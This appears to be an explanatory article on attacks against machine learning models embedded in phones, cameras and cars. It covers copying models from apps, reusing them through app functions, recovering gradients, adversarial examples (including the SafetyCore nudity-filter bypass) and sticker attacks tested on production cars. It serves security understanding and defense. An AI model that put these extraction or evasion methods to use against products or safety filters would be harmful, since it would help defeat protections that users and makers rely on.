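# Security risks of machine learning embedded in devices and software

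## How machine learning gets into products and what that exposes

Embedded machine learning means running a trained model inside a product (a device or an installed program) rather than on a remote server. A model consists of a series of mathematical operations and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine its behaviour. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. Makers normally train the model on large computers and ship it finished, so the product only has to do inference. Engineers also use the terms on-device AI (mostly for phones and apps), edge AI (for anything that computes near the source of the data) and TinyML (for the smallest chips).

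A single phone can hold hundreds of machine learning models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on one virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, including ones that sort text messages, rank contacts and analyse photos. To run such files, a product needs an inference engine, a software library that loads a model file and carries out its operations. Google's *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms* reports that the company's engine, LiteRT, is in more than 100,000 applications. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's engine of the same name performs billions of inferences a day in the company's apps and smart glasses.

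Embedding a model in a device creates a security problem because the model sits on hardware the buyer controls. The buyer of a camera, for example, can open the case, copy the storage and feed the model pictures for a month without anybody noticing. A cloud provider accepts inputs and returns outputs but keeps everything else on its own machines.

### Why makers run models locally

The most obvious reason to run a model on the device is to avoid delay. Self-driving vehicles, industrial automation and medical imaging need an answer in under 10 milliseconds, and a round trip to a data centre takes too long, according to *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*, a comparison of chips for running models (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026).

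Privacy can also require a model to run on the device. When Messenger adopted end-to-end encryption, Meta's servers could no longer read messages, so a model that identifies a message's language could no longer work there. Meta (2025) describes moving that model and several others onto the phone, and lists savings in server and network capacity among the benefits. A local model also works without a connection, which Google lists among the purposes of LiteRT.

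These benefits have limits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, that edge AI often processes data on the device but depends on the cloud for model updates, monitoring or fallback. Many devices ship with cloud services on by default, so pictures may leave the device even when the model runs locally. Some of the cost also moves from servers to the devices' hardware, energy use and maintenance across the fleet.

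### One model's path into a camera

Detecting people in camera images is the standard vision task for very small chips, according to *Wake Vision* (2024), which presents a dataset for it. Smart doorbells are an obvious use. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) provides a reference model that classifies images of 96 by 96 pixels as "person" or "no person". The model occupies 325 KB and is right about 86% of the time.

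The work starts with training. The reference model is trained on pictures from a public collection, and a picture counts as showing a person if at least one person fills more than 2.5% of it. Few camera makers would train a model from scratch. In *Deep Learning Processing Unit (DLPU) model conversion*, the security-camera company Axis points its developers to an example that retrains an existing detection model, so a product built this way contains someone else's weights from the start.

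Next comes compression, above all quantization: storing weights as small integers in place of floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer takes one byte where an ordinary floating-point weight takes four, and integer arithmetic costs less energy. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, give the usual formula. For a weight w, a scale s and a zero point z, the stored integer is

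w_q = clip(round(w/s + z))

where "clip" forces the result into the permitted range, for instance −128 to 127. The way back is

w ≈ s(w_q − z).

If w = 0.737, s = 0.01 and z = 0, dividing w by s gives 73.7, which rounds to 74. Converting back gives 0.74, an error of 0.003. Rounding can never change a weight by more than half of s, here 0.005, but clipping can cause larger errors. A weight of 1.5 would become 150, be clipped to 127, and convert back to 1.27. A larger s avoids the clipping but makes every other weight less precise.

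The values that flow through the network need scales too. Engineers choose these by running sample inputs through the model, which they call calibration. Axis' *TensorFlow model -> .tflite* recommends 100 to 200 varied images of scenes like those the camera will face. Baltieri and Peruzzi warn that a poor choice can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%, and some models lose far more than others. In their tests on a graphics card, the larger convolutional networks lost less than half a percentage point in 8-bit form. One small network designed for phones fell from 86% to 72% under one 8-bit method and to 33% under another. The model in the camera therefore differs slightly from the one in the laboratory, and sometimes greatly. The benchmark's accuracy requirement after quantization is 80%, which allows for this loss.

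Quantization does not prevent a thief from recovering a usable model, because the file must also contain the scale s and zero point z that the engine needs to interpret the weights. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt floating-point weights for the model in SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in images, and saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the original.

The maker then converts the model into a file that the chosen engine can load. An ExecuTorch file, for example, has two parts. The first is a list of instructions, each of which either calls a standard operation or sends a piece of the model to an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run models fast (also called a neural processing unit, or NPU). The second holds blocks of data, including the weights. Nachin and colleagues limit the standard operations to fewer than 300 so that each hardware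 vendor has a manageable number to support.

Conversion depends heavily on the chip. Axis describes a separate procedure for each of five chips, two of which require a compiler that the chip's vendor does not publish. Some models will not convert. Baltieri and Peruzzi found that, of twelve test models, the Hailo-8 accelerator could not run four and the Axelera Metis could not run six. A company that sells a camera in two versions with different chips may therefore be shipping two different models, and a security test of one establishes little about the other.

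The finished model file reaches the customer inside the device's firmware, inside an app or as a later download. Agyemang and colleagues report that Apple delivers models in three ways. Some are stored in the signed system volume and change only with the operating system, others ship as separate packages so that Apple can compare variants, and the rest are downloaded on demand. On Android, Google Play can deliver a model together with the engine that runs it to compatible devices, as Wang, Parikh and colleagues describe in *LiteRT* (2026).

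According to Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera* documentation, the image sensor loads the model at start-up. For every frame, a small processor on the sensor crops and scales the picture to the size the model needs, and an accelerator on the same sensor runs the model. The main computer receives the picture and the model's output, which consists of boxes around objects, each with a confidence value. Ordinary software then drops boxes below a set confidence, smooths the result over several frames because the raw output is noisy, and passes on what remains. In a commercial product, that result might start a recording, raise an alarm or open a gate.

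Updates are a weak spot on small hardware. A device that spends long periods offline gets its patches late. In *TinyML Security*, a survey of the smallest devices, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judge the standard protocol for encrypted connections too demanding for such hardware. They also rate eleven attacks on a common ten-point severity scale. Attacks on model updates and interception of the device's network traffic tie for the highest score, at 7.5.

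### From one-euro chips to vehicles

At the low end, machine learning runs on very limited hardware. Ascani and Cremon's *ExecuTorch on Microcontrollers* describes microcontrollers (single-chip computers for simple devices) that cost less than 10 euros, and some that cost less than one. A board that Huckelberry and colleagues consider typical has 640 KB of memory and runs at 120 MHz, compared with 8 GB and 3.2 GHz for a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone. The person detector fits on either device, but strong encryption and a hardened operating system may fit only on the phone.

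Vehicles are at the other end of the range. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) mentions pedestrian detection, passenger counting and road damage sensing among the tasks run on board. Installed software covers the middle. Instagram uses a local model to cut people out of photos, WhatsApp uses another to estimate available bandwidth, and Google's Chrome browser contains a language model, Gemini Nano. An app maker has less control than a camera maker, because the app has to run on phones that somebody else designed and that the owner may have unlocked.

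The Canadian guidance sorts edge AI by technique into eight kinds and names a typical weakness for each.

| Kind | What it does | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based systems | Apply if-then rules that people wrote | Someone changes a rule or threshold, such as a pressure alarm moved from 150 to 500 psi |
| Search, planning and optimization | Work out routes or schedules | False map data sends a robot along an unsafe route |
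| Probabilistic reasoning | Combines uncertain data from several sources | A small, steady bias in the inputs shifts the estimate without setting off an alarm |
| Classic machine learning | Decision trees and similar older models | Theft or alteration of the model file; manipulation of the data it processes |
| Computer vision pipelines | Interpret images or video | A pattern placed in view misleads the system with no digital break-in |
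| Deep learning (non-generative) | Neural networks that classify, detect or predict | Adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets them wrong; flaws in the software or hardware that runs the model |
| Generative AI and small language models | Produce content or interpret complex commands | Prompt injection, meaning text in the material a model reads that it then follows as an instruction |
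| Reinforcement learning and autonomy | Perceives, decides and acts in a loop, as in drones and vehicles | Physical tampering, misleading inputs and altered models, with immediate physical effects |

The kinds overlap. The people-detecting camera is a vision pipeline built on deep learning, and its confidence threshold is a rule. Anyone who can raise that threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 can make the camera miss most people without changing the neural network.

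### What an attacker can harm, and from where

A product with embedded machine learning has to protect the model, the data, the model's decisions and the host device. The model is worth money, and a copy of it helps in planning further attacks. The user's data passes through the device's memory during inference, and the weights can hold traces of the training data. The decisions matter most where something physical depends on them, such as a gate or a brake. The inference engine and the accelerator's drivers have bugs like any other software, and a flaw there can give an attacker a foothold on the host device that has nothing to do with detecting people.

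*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile apps that contain models, divides such a system into four layers. In a camera, the input interface is the sensor and the code that crops and scales the picture. The model artifact is the file that holds the weights. Runtime execution covers the engine and the accelerator that run the model. Hardware isolation is any barrier in the chip that separates the model's computation from the rest of the system, such as a trusted execution environment, and many of the smallest devices have none.

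The same survey distinguishes attackers by what they can reach. An input-level attacker controls only the model's input, for example by walking past the camera in a specially printed shirt. A model-level attacker can read or change the model file, and so can copy or rewrite the detector. An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the device while the model runs, for example by reading its memory or measuring its power use.

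This scheme starts from a finished product, so it leaves out attackers who act before the sale. A supplier of the pretrained weights, the conversion tool or the whole camera module could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The maker would then sign the tampered model, and it would pass every later integrity check. Agyemang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that whatever arrives through Apple's channels is authentic. That assumption is reasonable for Apple, which controls those channels, but much less so for a small camera company that downloads its starting model from a public repository. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organizations to vet pretrained models before deployment and to record where each component came from.

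### Attacking one's own device and attacking someone else's

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on who owns the device. An attacker who owns a camera, for example, can take it apart, attach instruments and try again after every failure. The owner may want to steal the model or defeat a restriction on the device. Huang and colleagues accordingly say that model-level attacks are often more practical than execution-level attacks, which are practical on the attacker's own instrumented device but much harder on someone else's.

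They also consider input-level attacks less practical, because users normally control what goes into their own phones. That holds for an app that processes photographs taken by the phone's owner, but it fits a doorbell camera poorly, because the camera is meant to process images of whoever comes to the door. Messages are similar. Agyemang and colleagues treat a remote sender of texts or media as the weakest of their attackers, but also as the one who matters most for features such as spam filtering.

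An attacker can also buy one product, study its model and design a misleading input that will probably work on every unit with the same model file. Different products can share these files. All 22 model files of one common type in iPadOS 26.0.1 were byte-for-byte identical to their iPhone counterparts. Altering the model is different, because changing the copy on one device does not affect the others. To alter the model on someone else's device, the attacker has to break into the device or the update channel, or persuade the owner to install a tampered app. For models in an iPhone's sealed system volume, the attacker needs to break the phone's start-up protections even after gaining full administrative access. Reports of attacks on embedded models do not always make clear which of these situations they describe, although the risk differs considerably between them.

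### Why a model is not like ordinary code

A conventional program reaches the device as machine instructions that an analyst has to interpret, while a model usually arrives as data. Guyomard and colleagues explain that the file describes a series of standard layers and their learned numbers, and a separate engine supplies the instructions that carry them out. Few engines are in wide use, and most are open source, because writing fast code for every chip is expensive and companies would rather share it. The file formats are therefore public and easy to recognise, and a tool that can read one app's model can read thousands. A bug in one engine also affects every product that includes it. Protections designed for code may not extend to model files. Apple's system checks the seal on its system volume at start-up, but does not check individual data files again when it uses them.

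Repairing a model also differs from repairing a conventional program. If a conventional program lets the wrong person through a gate, a programmer can usually find the faulty condition and correct it. If the camera misses a person in a certain striped shirt, the error comes from thousands of weights acting together, which also produce the correct answers, rather than from a faulty line of code. The maker can add that shirt to the training data, but Guyomard and colleagues argue that countless slightly different patterns will still fool the camera because they come from the same region of possible inputs. Training on many adversarial examples at once helps somewhat but tends to reduce accuracy on normal pictures. Either approach produces new weights, which the maker must quantize, convert and test again for each chip, then deliver to every installed camera.

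## Copying a model out of a device

An attacker can use software to copy an embedded model in two ways. Static extraction takes the model file out of the installed package without running anything. Dynamic extraction waits for the product to load the model, and decrypt it if necessary, then copies it from memory. Huang and colleagues class static extraction as a model-level attack and dynamic extraction as an execution-level one. Static extraction needs only the package, which anyone can download for most Android apps, so a script can process thousands of apps. Dynamic extraction needs a phone under the attacker's control and someone to run the feature that uses the model. Measuring a chip's power use or radiation can also reveal a model, but the attacker has to work on one device at a time.

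### Finding the file

An Android app is a compressed archive, which the attacker unpacks and searches for files in a known model format. File names often indicate the format, since models for Google's LiteRT engine normally end in ".tflite", but they are not reliable. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the main study of model theft from apps, reports a manual check of 100 apps, 24 of which followed no clear naming convention. The study's search tool therefore also considers folder names, file size and whether the package contains an inference engine.

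The tool then has to distinguish readable models from encrypted ones. Sun and colleagues used the entropy of the file's bytes:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of bytes in the file that have the value i, from 0 to 255. If all 256 values are equally common, every p_i is 1/256 and H is 8, the maximum. Good encryption makes bytes look random, so an encrypted file scores very close to 8. In readable models, some byte values are more common than others, and these models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers ruled out compressed files, which also score high, and counted the remaining files as encrypted if they scored above 7.99.

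Static extraction also works on iPhones, but it is harder. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. They report that Apple's own engine, Core ML, withholds trained weights even from third parties who have the model file, which makes its models harder to copy than the usual Android ones.

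### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encrypting the stored file, known as encryption at rest, defeats static extraction, but even a strong cipher cannot stop someone who controls the device. An inference engine multiplies inputs by the actual weights, so the app must contain or obtain the key, decrypt the file and put the unencrypted weights in memory. Encryption protects a stolen laptop because the thief does not know the owner's password. The maker of an embedded model wants to keep out the device's owner, but the device has to decrypt the model whenever the owner uses the feature.

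Storing the key in a security chip can prevent an attacker from copying it, but the decrypted weights still end up in ordinary memory unless isolated hardware also runs the model. In *KeyDroid*, Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2025) analysed 490,119 Android apps and found that 56.3% of those declaring that they process sensitive user data make no use of the phone's trusted hardware. That figure covers keys in general, not just model keys.

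Sun and colleagues tested how much encryption helps in practice. They kept their tool simple to imitate a competent but not exceptional attacker with a phone. It monitors the app's memory while the feature runs and identifies a model by typical contents, such as layer names, or by a size that matches the encrypted file. Most apps left the decrypted model in memory until they released the space, which made this easy. For 12 of the 15 models that the researchers describe in detail, copying the memory at that point was enough to obtain the model.

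The researchers selected 82 apps with apparently encrypted models and triggered the machine-learning feature in 29. In the other 53, they never got a model running to attack. They recovered a decrypted model from 18 of the 29 apps, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. The rate applies only to those 29 apps, many of which the researchers had picked because their models were popular, but later papers repeat the higher figure as if it applied to encrypted app models in general.

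Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the tool still found the unencrypted models in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model takes as input, on the theory that nobody could use the model without the list. The researchers captured the decrypted list as well.

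Suppliers sell the same model to many customers, so one successful extraction can expose many products. The 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps, about 40% of the apps in the study with protected models. The most widely shared model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. A weakness in any one of them could let an attacker copy the model, even if the other 80 protected it well.

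Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors and received five replies. Two vendors said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for hardware support. One vendor had not known that its models could leak.

Encryption at rest is still worth having. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) judge it highly effective against large-scale copying in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, because an attacker can no longer copy models simply by unpacking every app in a store. Decryption is also fast, taking 0.02 seconds for a 1 MB file when they measured it on a Pixel 6 phone.

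### How many apps leave their models readable

In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) made the first count, finding encryption on 23 of 120 models from Android apps. Sun and colleagues then searched 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and identified 1,468 with models on the device. Of these apps, 602 did not encrypt their models. In an accuracy test, the tool used for the search missed 30 of 219 known machine-learning apps, so the true number of such apps was probably somewhat higher.

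Encryption rates differed widely between app stores. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. One Chinese store supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, so the widely quoted overall figure of 41% without protection mostly reflects that store. On Google Play, about three quarters were unprotected.

Three later studies used bigger or newer collections. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) classified the models in 1,511 popular apps that were on Google Play in September 2021. Nayan and colleagues ran Sun and colleagues' search tool on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) searched more than seven million packages and found 56,682 AI apps, including some that use cloud services.

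| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 120 models | 19% encrypted; 39% obfuscated, including the encrypted ones |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps | 41% without encryption |
| Ren and colleagues | 15,435 models | 61% readable, 37% in a custom format, 2% encrypted |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models | 49% extracted in readable form; 34% after removal of duplicates |
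| Li and colleagues | Models from their AI apps | 520 encrypted, given as 0.25% |

These percentages do not form a trend, because the studies count different things and define protection differently. An app with one encrypted model and nine readable ones can look protected in a count of apps and mostly unprotected in a count of models. Ren and colleagues count a custom format that common tools cannot parse as a kind of protection. Under Sun and colleagues' stricter definition, 98% of the models in that sample would count as unprotected. Li and colleagues' percentage is hard to interpret, because 520 would be 2.2% of the 23,466 models they mention elsewhere.

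The drop from 49% to 34% in Nayan and colleagues' data means that readable models are more often duplicates, which is consistent with developers reusing the same free components. The share of models the researchers could extract also rose between 2020 and 2023, despite several years of published warnings.

A search found no comparable count from 2025 or 2026. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering compiled models, still relies on Sun and colleagues and on *DeMistify* to describe how exposed app models are. The share of readable models could be quite different now, particularly because phones carry many more models than they did.

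### Using a model without extracting it

An attacker may not need the weights to use a model. An app that recognises faces, for example, contains a function that takes a picture and returns an answer. Anyone who can call that function with their own pictures can use the model, even if it is encrypted, because the app decrypts it.

Ren and colleagues automated this approach. Their tool finds the app's inference libraries and traces back through its code to the outermost functions that lead to them. It then works out the order and arguments of the calls to those functions and repeats the calls with new input. Licence checks usually happen inside these functions, so the app passes the check with its own licence.

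The researchers started from 427,471 free apps, which their software narrowed to 2,207 candidates. One person then installed and checked each candidate, leaving 1,511. The tool succeeded on 1,250 of them (83%), meaning that the output matched the app's own. It worked on 940 of 1,025 apps with custom formats, 274 of 401 with readable models, and 38 of 85 with encrypted models. The success rate was higher for custom formats than for readable models, so an unusual file format seems to offer no protection against this method.

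Reuse in this sense gives an attacker less than a copy would, because the attacker still needs the app and a device to run it on, and cannot retrain the model or study its weights. This is still enough for the business Ren and colleagues describe, in which someone runs other companies' apps on servers and offers their functions to the public for free.

### Recovering compiled models and gradients

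Some products contain no model file. A neural network compiler such as TVM can turn a model into machine code, and MACE, an engine from the phone maker Xiaomi, can convert one into C++ source code that becomes part of the app. The result looks like ordinary software but is far more regular, because each layer becomes a set of loops that multiply and add. The program also still has to store the weights.

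REDLC, a recovery tool described by Huang and colleagues, exploits this regularity in programs compiled with TVM. It reconstructs which operation feeds which, and uses machine learning to infer each operation's type and settings from the disassembled code. From this it generates a model that an attacker can retrain. *NeuroDeX* also addresses compiled on-device models. Compilation therefore makes copying slower and more specialised, but the attacker still has the weights.

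Even an intact model file usually doesn't support computing gradients, which attackers want. If the model's output for an input image x is f(x), the gradient is the list of values ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ and so on, one for each pixel. Each value gives the direction and rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. An attacker who wants to mislead the model can use these values to choose which pixels to alter. Retraining the model requires the same kind of calculation for its weights.

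Inference engines on phones generally do not compute gradients, because inference does not need them. Quantization is a second obstacle to using gradients, because rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

REOM, another tool in Huang and colleagues' survey, gets around this by converting the file through ONNX, an exchange format for models, into a version that supports gradients. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt floating-point weights from SafetyCore for a similar purpose. A later tool, TIM, also recovers details of operations that conversion removed and reconstructs the app's code for preparing inputs and reading outputs. The input code matters because a model that expects pixel values between −1 and 1 gives meaningless results if it receives values from 0 to 255.

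Copying a model does not by itself give an attacker a working attack. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 245 models from 62,583 apps. Existing methods for generating adversarial examples could directly attack only 6.53% of the models. The researchers raised this to 47.35% with their own methods, partly by training substitutes for models they could not inspect.

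### What a copy is worth

The simplest benefit of copying a model is using it without paying. Sun and colleagues found that the supplier Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices. The supplier of such a licence has few ways to detect theft. They also found 60 cases of different companies sharing one licence, including one licence in the apps of 12 companies, which suggests that some had copied it.

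Sun and colleagues put the saved development cost at $772,040. Nearly all of that is a year's salary for five engineers, so the estimate depends heavily on the guess about team size. Some models are worth nothing to a thief because they are already public. Li and colleagues found 175 apps that used openly published models under new names, using a method that could detect only exact copies of 90 known files.

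An attacker with a private copy of a model can also test it without limit. A cloud provider can watch for suspicious series of queries, restrict access or deliberately make its answers less precise (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). None of these defenses applies to a model on the attacker's own phone.

Ren and colleagues showed the effect with an app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They ran a large public collection of face pictures through its model and trained substitute models on its outputs. They made adversarial examples against each substitute and tested them on the original. With 3,000 training pictures, 11% of the examples fooled the original. With 24,000 pictures, far more than a cloud service might have let them submit, 42% did.

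In Sun and colleagues' study, 872 of the 1,468 apps contained software that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Banks and lenders use such checks to verify customers, and the researchers warn that a copied model would make it easier to take out a loan in somebody else's name.

### Clues about the training data

Two kinds of attack try to exploit the traces of training data in the weights. One is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they have already seen. If a model for skin disease gives one photograph a confidence of 0.99 and similar photographs about 0.85, that is weak evidence that the first was a training example, and therefore that the person in it was a patient. A copy of the model helps because the attacker can make any number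 of comparisons and see raw confidence values that the app might hide.

Model inversion reconstructs what a model's training data looked like. For example, with a model that identifies people, an attacker can start from random noise and use gradients to adjust it until the model classifies it as a particular person with high confidence. The result may resemble that person's face. The conversion tools described above are especially useful for inversion because it needs gradients at every step.

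There is little evidence for either attack on models from real products. Nayan and colleagues list membership inference among the attacks that a stolen model makes easier, but they tested only extraction. Ren and colleagues report that 90.3% of the apps they could reuse returned detailed numerical output, and suggest that this could help to recover training data, but they did not try it. For now, the risk to shipped models is an extrapolation from how these attacks work in general. It should be greatest for models trained on a company's own sensitive records, and there is nothing to leak from a model trained entirely on public pictures.

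### Where copying still fails

Recovering a complete model remains difficult for many products. Huang and colleagues call model stealing "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and engines. Nayan and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' memory tool on newer apps. Of roughly 3,000 distinct models, only 27 were both encrypted and in a format the tool could handle. They tested it on ten of these, chosen at random, and recovered no complete, usable model.

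Some of the reasons were technical. The tool depends on recognising a model in memory, but it had trouble finding where the model began and ended. It also supports only certain formats, while developers have been moving to a wider range of engines. Only about 7% of the models in the collection were pure TensorFlow models, the kind that much of the research addresses. An attacker who recovers a file in an unfamiliar format must still work out what the inputs and outputs mean.

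Other attempts failed for reasons that had little to do with protecting models. Some apps would not run under observation, and others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account to start the feature. Sun and colleagues had met the same obstacles. These obstacles hinder a researcher who wants to test a thousand apps, but they would hardly stop a local competitor who wants the model from one app.

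## Inputs that mislead or overload a model

A copy of a model helps an attacker make adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the original model gets wrong. The attacker does not change anything inside the product. Other inputs do not change the model's answer but make the model run slowly or use more power.

### Why small changes work

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is

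s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b

where b is a constant. Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. Where a weight is positive, adding ε to the input raises the score by ε·w_i. Where it is negative, subtracting ε raises the score by ε·|w_i|. Choosing the right direction for every value gives the largest possible shift:

Δs = ε · Σ|w_i|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If the values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record is 1/255, which is too small to notice. With an average |w_i| of 0.01, the sum of |w_i| is about 1,505, and the score moves by 1,505/255, or about 5.9. Many classifiers turn a score s into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A shift of 5.9 is just enough to move the probability from 5% (s = −2.94) to 95% (s = +2.94).

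Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015. A model can therefore handle grainy camera images well and still fail on a deliberate pattern. A deliberate pattern also causes a smaller shift when there are fewer inputs. A 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values, so with the same average weight, an attacker would need to change each value by five or six steps instead of one for the same shift.

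A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for small changes it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ δ_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The fast gradient sign method changes every value by ε in the direction its gradient indicates. The gradients change as the image changes, so one big step can fail. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to each value within ε. Thousands of tiny changes also add up in deep networks, but the figure of 5.9 does not carry over, since their gradients differ from image to image. Guyomard and colleagues point out that text is harder to attack this way because an attacker cannot change a word by 1/255.

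### The SafetyCore case

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 as an Android service that other apps can use to check content. When Guyomard and colleagues studied it in 2025, only Google Messages used it. If the model detects nudity in a picture, Messages blurs the picture and shows a warning. The check runs on the phone so that the picture does not have to go to a server.

On a Pixel 6 phone with Android 15, the researchers searched the files that the service had downloaded and found an unencrypted LiteRT model, which they recognised by its standard file marker. They then had to work out what the model did. Its input had the shape of a 224 by 224 colour image, and its layers resembled those of a well-known family of image classifiers. It returned four numbers. Some of these were above 0.5 for explicit pictures, but all were below 0.5 for harmless ones. The last operation mapped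 each number separately to a value between 0 and 1, which suggested that one picture could have several labels.

From these clues, the researchers inferred the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the model is during training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, but an attacker can use the same formula to adjust the picture to increase it.

Quantization did not protect the model. The researchers computed the altered pictures on the floating-point version they had rebuilt from the file, and those pictures also fooled the original 8-bit model.

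The experiment used three harmless pictures with changes meant to be imperceptible. The model classified all three as explicit, and Messages blurred them when the researchers sent them to an Android phone. The reverse attack, in which an explicit picture arrives unblurred, is more serious. The researchers say the same method achieves this, but for ethical reasons they did not demonstrate it. They conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, for any picture, because all Android phones share the model.

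Three pictures and no success rate are weak support for such a broad conclusion, although the mathematics is the same in both directions. The conditions also favoured the attack. The researchers saved the pictures at exactly the model's input size, and they used PNG format because JPEG compression would have removed part of the added pattern. A messaging service that shrinks or compresses pictures might weaken the attack. The researchers also tried to reconstruct what the training pictures looked like, a technique called model inversion. They think this failed because the pictures in each class were too varied.

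### Attacks through similar public models

Before tools such as REOM could convert an app's model into a version with gradients, attackers needed a substitute model that supported gradients. Many developers retrain only the last layers of a free public model, so the public model supports gradients and shares most of its weights with the app's model. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) used such public models to fool all ten Android apps they tried.

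Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, made the substitute more precise. Their software compares an app's model with public models layer by layer and treats a match of at least 80% as a sign of common origin. It then checks which layers still have identical weights to find how much the developer retrained. The attacker retrains the same public model in the same way, but for the simpler task of distinguishing the class under attack from the one the app most often confuses it with. Adversarial examples that fool this substitute often fool the app too.

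The researchers collected 63,112 apps from Google Play and extracted models from 394 of them. They set aside 280 that used only Google's standard vision models. Of the remaining 114, 53 contained retrained public models, and the attack succeeded on 38 of those, or 72%. This is the share of apps that altered pictures could fool, and it is a poor guide to how often a given picture works. In laboratory tests with 50 pictures per setting, the best version of the attack fooled a traffic-sign model 78% of the time and flower-recognition models between 20% and 66% of the time. Some attacks on real apps failed for mundane reasons, such as a missing list of class names or too few example pictures for an unusual task like recognising prostate cancer.

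Attackers now have less need for a substitute model on Android, because they can convert an app's own model directly. Substitutes remain useful against iPhone apps, where Apple's engine does not expose the weights. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on iPhone apps that used the models from the apps' Android versions as substitutes.

### Stickers, light and false signals

A picture file can reach the model exactly as the attacker made it, but a camera captures a printed pattern from changing distances and angles and in varying light, so changes of 1/255 would be lost. Physical attacks therefore usually use bold patterns in a limited area, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centering systems leave their lane within a driver's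 reaction time.

Projected light leaves no sticker behind, but it needs suitable lighting and a flat surface nearby. Attackers can also spoof sensor signals. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so sending it extra pulses can create points where there is no object. Sound can disturb the gyroscopes that keep a drone level. In these cases the model may process its data correctly, but the data are false. These attacks on sensors have a limited range, which Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) give in *FlyTrap* as one reason an attacker would want to bring a drone closer.

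### Tests on cars and drones

Most research on physical attacks uses academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested production cars instead in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands and tried three published methods that use stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. They designed the stickers using two public models because they had no access to the cars' own models. They ran each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model three times.

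In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the one the attacker had used. One method had worked in 89.8% of such cases, including on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. The two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so whether a published attack works can depend entirely on the product it targets.

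Memory may be part of the explanation. When the researchers showed a car a sign for as little as one second and then hid it for a minute, three of the four cars still reacted to it on passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the camera could register it. Suppose there are ten such moments and a sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making a false sign appear takes only one success, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives an overall chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

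Memory cannot fully explain these results, however, because the car that the stickers fooled had a memory for signs, and the only car without one resisted all six attacks on it. The stickers probably did not transfer well from the public models to the cars' own models. An attacker with a copy of a car's model might do better. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine, and three runs would probably miss an attack that works one time in twenty.

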